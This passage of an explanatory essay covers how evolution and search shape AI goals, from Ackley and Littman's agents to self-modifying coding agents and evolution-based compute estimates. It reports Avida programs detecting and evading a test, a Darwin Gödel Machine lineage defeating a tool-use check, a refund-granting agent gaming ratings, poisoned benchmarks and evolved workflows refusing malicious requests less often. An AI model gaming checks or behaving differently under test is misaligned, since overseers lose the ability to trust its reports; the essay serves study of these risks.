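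The original paper gave few of its settings and no code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and published both. In their version, the signal from a plant rises from 0.5 at a distance of four squares to 1 when it is next to the agent. A step north that brings a plant from three squares away to two raises the signal from 0.67 to 0.83. If the evaluation network gives plants in the north a weight of +2, this step adds 0.33 to the weighted sum, so the agent learns to approach plants. With a weight of −2, the same step would teach it to avoid its own food, so evolution can change what an agent learns to seek by changing the sign of one inherited number.

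### How long the populations survived

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with agents that did only one of these, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. Populations that did both lasted longest, and those that only learned did better than those that only evolved. The paper included no averages or statistical tests, so the best figures come from a version rebuilt by Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo. They ran 4,000 trials per condition and stopped each one when every agent had died or after 2,000 steps.

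| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Median | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Neither (fixed weights) | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

Most of the benefit came from learning. Populations with learning alone could not refine their judgements over generations but outlived the fixed-weight populations by 109 steps. Evolution added another 61 steps, and some of that gain may have come from better inborn actions rather than better goals. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of if-then rules, populations with both learning and evolution gained 202 steps, so the form of the controller mattered more than whether evolution could shape it.

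These trials were probably too short for evolution to do much. Evolution without learning did worse than random movement, perhaps because mutation had more effect than selection over so few generations. Ackley and Littman saw their most interesting changes in runs of more than 3 million steps.

### Judgements that became unnecessary

In those long runs, some agents inherited the judgement that plants were good and learned to approach them. Over many generations, selection then favoured agents whose action networks made them approach plants from birth. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that individuals first have to learn gradually becomes inborn, although learning does not directly change the genes.

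Once a behaviour is inborn, the judgement that used to teach it has less effect on survival. Ackley and Littman found agents that were born good at evading carnivores but had inherited bad judgements about them. According to the passage quoted by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, the action network had apparently "shielded" the evaluation network from selection. An agent that already avoids carnivores has few chances to learn the wrong lesson about them, so mutations can spoil the judgement with little effect on its survival.

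Shielding makes it hard to say what such an agent's goal is. An observer would conclude from its behaviour that it aims to avoid carnivores, but might conclude the opposite from its evaluation network. This would matter if carnivores began to move in a way that made the inborn response fail, because the agent would then have to rely on learning guided by the network's bad judgements.

Traits that help an individual can also fail to help its descendants. Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* describes how Ackley edited the genes of some well-adapted creatures so that they could use resources they had not evolved to use. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This is one anecdote without published measurements, but it illustrates how hard it is for a designer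 to predict which traits will help a population survive in such a world.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

Ackley and Littman showed that evolution can produce goals, but not why it should favour one goal over another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a search problem. They separated fitness, which judges an agent's whole life, from reward, the signal the agent learns from at each step. For an agent $A$ that lives in an environment $M$ and learns from reward $r$, let $h(A,M,r)$ be the history of its life and $F$ the fitness of that history. The optimal reward is

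$$r^* = \arg\max_r\ \mathbb{E}_M\big[F(h(A,M,r))\big],$$

the reward that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might be born into.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward is fitness itself, using an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained one point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Eating removed hunger for only one step and had no effect if the agent was thirsty. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of one in ten per step. Drinking added nothing to fitness directly, but the agent had to keep drinking for food to relieve its hunger.

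The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one over a lifetime of 75,000 steps was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone included a penalty of this kind. When the penalty was too large, agents spent so much time drinking that they ate too little.

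The thirst penalty helps because the agent learns slowly. It uses Q-learning, which estimates an action's value from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next situation. When the agent first finds food, only the last action before the meal gets credit. On a later visit, the action before that gets some, and so on back along the route. The water is at least five moves away, so an agent rewarded only for eating needs many trips to learn that drinking is worthwhile. With a penalty for thirst, it can learn this as soon as it drinks.

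An agent with unlimited experience could work out the value of water from a reward for food alone, so the optimal reward depends on the agent's limits as well as the world. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, describes the same effect in agents with limited computing power, which can do better with a well-chosen reward than with the designer's own objective.

A search can favour a goal that differs from the one it selects for, because fitness often arrives too late or too rarely to teach an agent much. Agents do better if they value something that comes earlier and usually leads to fitness. Human drives such as hunger may have a similar origin. The difference between reward and fitness is then an advantage in the environments where the search took place, so more selection would not remove it.

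In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues hid food in two closed boxes. An agent had to open a box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so agents opened them repeatedly during the first half, even though this could not raise their fitness then. When food appeared, they were ready to eat it immediately, while agents with the best hunger-based reward still had to learn how.

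The researchers let reward depend on the boxes but did not specify that opening them should be rewarding, so opening them fits the definition of an unspecified goal. They tried every reward function in their set instead of evolving reward functions. Their results therefore show which rewards a thorough search would select, but not how the outcome changes with the amount of search.

### Evolving reward functions as code

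Trying every possible reward function works only when there are few of them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) instead evolved reward functions as programs, and found some that helped agents learn better than the task's natural reward did.

Language models made this approach practical for more complicated robots. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. The model wrote a batch of reward functions, and the system trained a separate agent with each one. The system scored the agents on the task, then showed the model the best reward function with statistics from training and asked for improved versions. Across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot body, Eureka's reward functions outperformed those written by human experts on 83 per cent of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of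 52 per cent.

Many of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones, and a few were negatively correlated but still worked better than them. As in the hungry-and-thirsty example, the most useful reward need not resemble the one a person would write. But people still chose the task and its score, and they could read the reward code before using an agent trained on it. An evaluation network's weights are harder to read, at least when the network is large.

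The reward code alone is not enough to predict what the trained agent will pursue. The forum post *Reward Function Design* explains that agents that plan ahead usually judge their plans with a learned estimate of future reward, not the reward function itself. Training makes the estimate closely match the reward function in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones. An agent produced by a system like Eureka could therefore depart from its designers' intentions because the evolved reward differs from the task score, or because the learned estimate differs from the evolved reward.

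### Exploits without a goal

Most of the surprises collected by Lehman and colleagues in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* don't need that explanation. One researcher evolved virtual creatures to jump, and measured how high their centre of gravity rose. Some scored well by being tall towers that never moved. The researcher then instead measured the height reached by whichever part had started closest to the ground. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot upwards as it toppled.

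In another case, a program-repair system had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and the evolved program always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. Like the toppling creature, it did the same thing on every run, and selection kept it because it scored highly.

An example from Avida, a world of self-copying programs, looks more like deception. To prevent mutations that made programs reproduce faster, Charles Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates in the main population rose anyway, because programs had evolved to respond to the test's inputs and stop copying themselves there. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble those in the main world, and programs evolved that used their faster behaviour only some of the time, so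 some still passed the test.

Different behaviour during a test is weak evidence that an agent has a goal. A person who behaved differently when tested would probably have a plan to avoid detection, but an Avida program needs only a simple instruction that depends on the input, and selection had removed the programs without one. Ofria's experience also means that researchers shouldn't use a test for goals to decide which agents reproduce, because evolution will then favour agents that pass the test, however they behave elsewhere.

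### Evidence that an agent has a goal

Better evidence comes from changing the environment so that a goal and a habit would lead to different behaviour, for example by blocking the agent's usual route to a result. If the agent finds another route to the same result, a goal explains this more simply than a separate habit for each situation.

Damoulas and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep internal drives, such as energy, at a target level. In two versions of the experiment, evolution set the reward for changes in the drives, and each agent learned which actions to take. In a third version, evolution set the value of each action directly, and the agents did not learn. The researchers then reversed the effects of the actions every generation, so an action that had raised a drive now lowered it. After some early fluctuations, agents with evolved rewards reached perfect scores in successive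 generations. Agents with evolved action values failed to adapt, and their scores fell sharply even when the reversals came only once every 600 generations.

An evolved reward stayed useful because it depended on an action's result rather than on the action itself. But every agent learned from scratch in a single environment, so none had to find a new way to reach an old goal. Each learning agent also got at least 10,000 practice cycles that the others did not get. Fitness measured how well an agent satisfied its drives, so rewarding that satisfaction was almost the same as rewarding fitness.

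Researchers can separate an evolved goal from fitness by removing the benefit that made the goal useful, as the boxes without food did. Taking the food out of the hungry-and-thirsty world would be a similar test, though Singh and colleagues did not try it. Fitness would stay at zero whatever the agent did, but under the rewards in the table, the agent would lose 0.01 per step when not thirsty and 0.05 when thirsty, so it should learn to stay by the water. An agent rewarded only for eating would have no reason to prefer the water.

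Suppose instead that food stays available and thirst no longer prevents eating. The best reward function gives 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, so with enough experience the agent should learn to stay at the food and never drink. In the original world, agents were so rarely fed and thirsty at once that those two numbers had little effect on fitness. Selection barely constrains the parts of a goal that concern rare situations, and those parts can determine what the agent does when the world changes.

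Psychologists use a stricter test on animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, make that food unpleasant in a different setting, and then see whether the rat presses less when it next has the chance, before it can learn anything new about the lever. A rat that presses less is acting on what it expects the lever to bring. A basic Q-learning agent would fail this test because its stored values change only when it tries the actions again. It can seek water in the sense that its rewards favour water, without representing water as an outcome.

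Researchers can also change the suspected goal directly. In Ackley and Littman's world, a researcher could reverse the evaluation network's weights for plants, leave the action network alone, and see whether the agent gradually learned to avoid plants. If its behaviour never changed, the evaluation network would not be guiding it. This test is easy when the designer has built a separate evaluation network, but many evolved agents don't have one.

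John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, describes a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute of agents that change only through mutation, with no reward signal and no learning during life. In worlds where food was far from water, agents with a sense of direction evolved to travel from the ocean to land and back. This behavior evolved more reliably in larger worlds, where bigger populations could recover from early accidents and harmful mutations.

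An agent could make these purposeful-looking journeys by heading one way when short of food and the other way when short of water. Moving the food to the opposite side of the ocean would help to show whether the agent has a goal. An agent that kept walking to the old, empty land would be following a fixed response to its compass. One that searched elsewhere and then returned to the new source would give better evidence of a goal, especially if its ancestors had never lived in a world where the food moved.

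## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Random mutation changed most of the agents in these simulated worlds, but a coding agent can write its own changes. Its scaffold, which gives a language model instructions and tools for reading, editing and running code, is itself code that the agent can edit.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change helps. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on a coding benchmark.

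### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement.
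3. The parent makes that improvement to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks and, if it passes that stage, on about 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the top agents get another 140.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

If an agent solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

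$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

Only the scaffold evolves, while the language models' weights, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. The search can therefore improve how an agent uses its model, but not the model itself. Successful edits let the agent view part of a file, replace a single passage, attempt a task several times and ask another model to pick the best attempt.

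### Results and what caused them

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench and from 14 to 38 per cent on a 50-task sample of Polyglot. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51 per cent of the same SWE-bench tasks with the same model.

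On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored only 30.7 per cent. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both the 50-task sample and the full set, so the sample was not noticeably easier. Some of the apparent gain on the sample probably came from selecting an agent whose high score was partly luck, as in the noisy selection of scaffolds described earlier, or from edits that suited those particular tasks.

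The researchers also removed or changed parts of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because a bad edit damaged the agent that had to write the next one. The full system could return to an older agent or keep modifying a weak one. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

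Self-modification mattered less than the archive. When the starting agent wrote every edit, the search still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. The full system's SWE-bench run had the same number of iterations as the run with this fixed editor but cost more than twice as much. Zhang and colleagues report that gains with the fixed editor tapered off quickly. Lucky runs of the full system are unlikely to explain its whole lead on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

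Some of the evolved code worked well with other models. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. However, the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent by just over one percentage point with each of two other models. Many of its edits may have compensated for weaknesses of the model used during the search.

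### Later systems

Agents with high scores do not always have the best descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an agent's own score predicted the best score among its descendants on SWE-bench. The correlation was 0.29 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 in SICA, a similar system from 2025.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents by the combined success rate of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose every agent attempts ten tasks. One agent solves six, but its two children solve four and two, for a combined rate of 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. Another solves only five, but its children solve six and seven, for a combined rate of 60 per cent, so the system favours the second family. This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with later success, or 0.51 when agents that attempted few tasks counted as much as those that attempted many.

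With 800 task attempts, the new system raised its score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 40 to 56.7 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent and SICA 50 per cent, though SICA ran into repeated errors less than halfway through. The new system beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks, which could easily be luck, but it clearly used less processor time, at 517 hours compared with 1,231.

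In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the agent more evidence for each edit by letting it compare its own attempts at several tasks, or its attempt at one task with another agent's. After 200 task attempts and 24 edits, its score on about 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 51 to 93 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 78 per cent with the same budget. Removing either kind of comparison lowered the final score to between 75 and 80 per cent. The agent's score also rose from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on a harder benchmark that the search had not used.

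Other successors change different parts of the process. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents combines separate branches of the archive, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer alongside the coding agent. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

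### Whether the searches were still improving

The final scores are a poor measure of progress from one system to the next, because the systems used different models and different sets of tasks, as *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) points out. It is more useful to ask what share of the starting agent's failures each search removed. On SWE-bench, the results were:

| System | Search effort | Before | After | Failures removed |
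|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 iterations | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 60 tasks | 800 task attempts | 40.0% | 56.7% | 28% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 500 tasks | 8,000 task attempts | 53.2% | 61.4% | 18% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, 60 tasks | 200 task attempts | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |

The starting agent in the last row scored higher than any of the final agents above it. The task sets differ, but the comparison suggests that switching to a newer model can raise scores more than searching over scaffolds for an older one.

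The longer Huxley-Gödel run removed a smaller share of failures than the shorter one, but this is weak evidence of saturation. The longer run started with a better agent, and testing an agent on every task took 500 attempts instead of 60. It also made ten times as many attempts but could add only about four times as many agents, because the system adds an agent only when the number of attempts, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the archive. That rule allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts and 220 after 8,000.

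These results don't show whether the search was still improving when it stopped. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would have brought further gains. The start and end of the 8,000-attempt run don't show what happened in between, and Liu and colleagues tested only one budget. On Polyglot, a longer run could have added at most seven points, because their agent was already that close to a perfect score.

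*Position* did vary the budget in the twelve-step comparison mentioned earlier. In the paper's system, A-Evolve, one language model analyses another's failures, edits its stored tools and notes, and keeps the edits that pass a set of checks. The tasks involved operating everyday apps, and each step covered ten task attempts. A-Evolve kept improving, while a method that only stored workflows from earlier attempts levelled off. In the main comparison, A-Evolve raised the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 32 to 64 per cent, while the stored workflows raised it to 46 per cent. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 86 to 90 per cent.

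The range is too short to show the shape of the curve, and with only 50 test tasks, one extra success raised the score by two points. The paper proposes a general "evolution-scaling hypothesis" that the best achievable performance always rises with the compute spent on evolution. Even if this is true, the gains could become too small to matter.

### Exploited and poisoned benchmarks

A separate Darwin Gödel Machine experiment was meant to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. In a case of score exploitation, one lineage earned a perfect score by defeating the check instead of fixing the fault. Another lineage did reduce the fault but scored only 1.67 out of 2, so selection by score alone would have favoured the lineage that defeated the check. Because a language model wrote the edits, the exploit could have been deliberate, unlike a random mutation, but the model's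 intent can't be determined from the score.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) considers an attack in which someone supplies a malicious benchmark so that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves towards writing insecure code. The attacker would have chosen what the corrupted agent does, so the agent would not have an unspecified goal in the sense used here.

### Safety behaviour that declines

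A search that rewards only coding ability could also weaken an agent's safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues monitored their agents and found no evidence of harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues did not run a dedicated safety audit. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for such a decline in agents that change their workflow, memory, weights or tools. Most of these agents are not evolved from a population, but they all change in response to their own experience.

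The workflow experiment is the closest to the Darwin Gödel Machine. A system called AFlow spent 20 iterations searching for a better way to solve coding problems with Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights did not change. When Shao and colleagues then asked for malicious code, the original workflow refused 36.3 per cent of the requests and the evolved one refused only 5.6 per cent.

The evolved workflow generated three answers and combined them in a step that tended to favour the most detailed. This could explain most of the decline in refusals without a new goal or any loss of training. If each answer had an independent 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only $0.363^3$, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. Answers to the same request are not independent, so the close match may be partly a coincidence, but a workflow that favours detailed answers will still tend to pass over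 refusals.

Memory had an even larger effect. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench, writing down strategies that had worked. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4 per cent. It produced working malicious code for 20.6 per cent of requests, up from 0.6 per cent. The added text weakened the effect of the model's safety training without changing its weights. Refusals rose back to 66.9 per cent when the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as a reference.

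In the experiments that did change the model's weights, the best explanation for the drop in safety is that the model lost some of its earlier training. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. Shao and colleagues tested models of this kind with 7 or 14 billion weights, and safety scores fell in all of them. The decline was gradual in the two they tracked over 200 training steps. A separate agent, trained to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. This can happen even when the self-generated training data contains nothing harmful. Fine-tuning with evolution strategies caused similar forgetting. Extra safety training afterwards helped only slightly, raising one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

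The tool experiments don't show a decline in safety, because they include no measurement from before the agents changed. Eight models created or used tools unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of 25 test cases, but they may have done so just as often from the start.

The result closest to a new goal came from a simulated customer-service agent that remembered its customers' ratings. It behaved safely for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to offer refunds too freely. Shao and colleagues found similar behaviour when they gave leading models invented histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. Several models took the shortcut in more than 60 per cent of cases, and none did so without the history. Because the histories were invented, the figure doesn't show how often agents would pick up such shortcuts on their own.

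The refunds are score exploitation, since they raised the ratings at the company's expense. The agent could have been pursuing high ratings or repeating a habit copied from its memory. To find out which, a researcher could tell the agent that customers now give low ratings after a refund. An agent pursuing ratings should stop offering refunds straight away, while one repeating a habit would probably continue.

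## Human evolution as a precedent for compute and for goals

Natural selection is the only evolutionary search that has produced general intelligence, so arguments from it rest on a single run that nobody can repeat. Forecasters have used the amount of computation behind natural selection as a rough upper limit on what a comparable AI might need. AI safety researchers cite it because it selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

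### How much computing evolution did

Ajeya Cotra estimated evolution's computation in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation, which multiplies three rough figures:

- Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds.
- About $10^{21}$ animals with neurons were alive at a typical moment. Most were tiny, and nematode worms alone number between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ today.
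- A typical animal's nervous system did the equivalent of about $10^4$ arithmetic operations per second, Cotra's figure for a nematode.

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Large brains add little to this total. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ operations per second each come to $7 \times 10^{24}$, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$. For most of history there were far fewer people, or none.

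The largest AI training runs are much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly $10^{27}$ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about twice the figure for Grok 4, which the research group Epoch AI had listed as the largest known run. These figures are uncertain because developers often disclose too little, so Epoch AI has to infer some of them from benchmark scores.

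Cotra's total is about $10^{14}$ times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, a training run would reach $10^{41}$ operations in about 20 years, though it would become extremely expensive to keep up. Each further tenfold increase would take another 1.4 years.

The gap doesn't show that gradient descent is $10^{14}$ times as efficient as evolution, because GPT-6 Astra learned from human writing, which evolved brains had already produced. A rerun of evolution would have to start without that writing.

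### How far the assumptions move the total

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected criticisms of Cotra's figure and worked out what each would do to it. The table combines some of their results with estimates based on figures from Sempere and from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

| Assumption | Total operations |
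|---|---|
| Cotra's estimate | $10^{41}$ |
| Ten times fewer or more animals | $10^{40}$ to $10^{42}$ |
| Earth's energy supply, used as efficiently as a human body or brain uses it | $2 \times 10^{40}$ or $6 \times 10^{40}$ |
| Earth's energy supply, adjusted down from the physical limit on computing | $10^{45}$ |
| $10^{25}$ neurons for a billion years, in the simplest or the most detailed model | $3 \times 10^{41}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |
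| A computer able to run Minecraft for every animal | $5 \times 10^{48}$ |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | $10^{60}$ |

The two energy estimates treat the Earth as a computer powered by the Sun. Ege Erdil, who proposed the method, started from the physical minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information and then made rough allowances for waste. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced those allowances with the energy a human body or brain uses per operation. They regard even the lower results as upper bounds, because the average organism probably processes information less efficiently than a person.

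Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They got a total of $10^{25}$ neurons by giving every insect as many as a fruit fly and multiplying by ten to account for other animals. The simplest models need about one operation per second for each neuron, and the most detailed need about $10^{10}$. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that rerunning evolution in one year would take $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second. The lower figure looks like a mistake, because $10^{25}$ neurons running a billion times faster than life would need at least $10^{34}$. The table uses the corrected value.

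Sempere objects that a rerun of evolution also has to simulate a world, because neurons need something to respond to. A single Minecraft world takes about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations per second, or $5 \times 10^{27}$ over the whole period, which is negligible next to the $10^{41}$ for the nervous systems. But one such world couldn't hold $10^{21}$ animals. If every animal needed that much computation for its surroundings, simulating the world would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the nervous systems.

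Nobody knows how detailed the simulated world would have to be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the question and gave up. The artificial worlds described earlier suggest the detail matters a great deal, since the original POET levelled off when its simple description of obstacle courses ran out of new combinations. Using more operations to run brains in a world like that might achieve very little.

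Other considerations lower the total. Shulman and Bostrom point out that selection for intelligence was only a small part of what evolution did. Intelligence uses energy and delays maturity, so in a dangerous environment it often gave no net advantage. Much selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. An engineer could avoid this waste by testing directly for reasoning in a much simpler world. Shulman and Bostrom say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

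That range is too wide for the estimate to settle much. A reduction of 14 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's total down to the compute budget of GPT-6 Astra. A reduction of 25 would leave $10^{16}$ operations, which can't be enough, since by Cotra's figures one human brain performs that many in ten seconds. The figure of $10^{41}$ is also a single point, so it doesn't show whether a tenth of the computation would have produced something nearly as capable or nothing of interest.

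### Why success says little about difficulty

Philosophers and technologists, including David Chalmers and Hans Moravec, have argued that if blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom found a gap in this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$, anyone who asks how likely this was lives on a planet where it happened. Evolution's success on Earth therefore doesn't show that success was likely, and a rerun of Earth's history might almost always fail to produce intelligence.

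How much this weakens the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. In a simple example with a million planets that have life, all of them produce observers if intelligence evolves easily, and only one does if it is hard to evolve. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. All observers find that they evolved, whichever theory is true, so your existence favours neither. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour theories on which more observers like you exist. If the two theories seemed equally likely at first, the theory that intelligence evolves easily becomes a million times as likely as the other.

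The Self-Indication Assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but it has a drawback. If you give any chance at all to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, it makes you certain that you live in one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence that would count under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone.

Some of that evidence comes from other animals. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but not necessarily more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from our ancestors, and so did crows. Evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

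This leaves the steps before and after unexplained. The unlikely step may have been the evolution of nervous systems, which that ancestor already had. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so.

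The timing of evolution gives another clue. Suppose intelligence requires $n$ "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time $t$ is then roughly proportional to $t^n$. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and people appeared with 1.1 billion left, they needed only 80 per cent of the time available. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears that early is

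$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^{n} = 0.8^{\,n}.$$

This gives 21 per cent for seven hard steps, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. It gives about 1 per cent for 20 steps and about one in five billion for 100. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and almost certainly not hundreds.

But the formula limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty. On planets where a step succeeded, the timing looks the same whether that step normally takes ten billion years or a trillion. The physicist Brandon Carter concluded from the timing on Earth that intelligence probably takes far longer to evolve, on average, than planets stay habitable. If it usually evolved much faster than that, it should have appeared here long ago, and he thought it unlikely that the typical time would happen to match a planet's habitable lifetime.

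Erdil estimated what this could add to Cotra's total. He used a model by Hanson with about six hard steps, in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on only one planet in $10^{20}$. The chance of success grows with the sixth power of time, so one run would need to last about $10^{20/6}$, or roughly 2,000, times as long, which takes far less than $10^{20}$ times the compute. With three steps, the factor would be about 5 million. Erdil put the correction at no more than 6 orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's estimate to at most $10^{47}$.

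The correction could also be zero. In Hanson's model, hard steps are on average evenly spaced through evolutionary history, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last 10 million years, as Erdil suggests, few or none of them were hard steps. An engineer who could start from something like an ape's brain would then not need to correct for luck, though nobody yet knows how to build one.

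### What people want and what selection favoured

Natural selection favours genes that become more common in a population. Biologists call this criterion inclusive genetic fitness, because a gene can spread through an animal's relatives as well as its own offspring. Yet people rarely plan their lives around how many copies of their genes they will leave. They pursue food, sex, status, affection, music and much else, and many use contraception to have sex without having children.

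Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, uses human evolution as a warning about AI. Our ape ancestors could not have reasoned about genetic fitness, so hunger and sexual desire guided them towards it. People later became able to understand fitness and plan for it, but they did not start to value it. They used their new intelligence to get more of what they already wanted. Soares fears a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not.

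The divergence between human desires and reproduction probably has the same cause as in Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agents, which did better when rewarded for things that lead to fitness than when rewarded for fitness alone. Like the judgements that Ackley and Littman's agents inherited, human desires serve reproduction only while the world stays similar to the one they evolved in. People still desire sex, for example, now that they can choose to have it without having children.

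Human evolution shows that selection for one result can produce capable agents that pursue other goals. Because it is only one case, it does not show how often this happens. Evolution also had no designer, so people's desires are only loosely comparable to AI goals that the designers did not specify.

### Pope's objection about discarded learning

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution had a structure that AI training lacks. Genes mostly shape how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and nearly everything it has learned disappears when the animal dies. The next generation starts again with slightly different genes.

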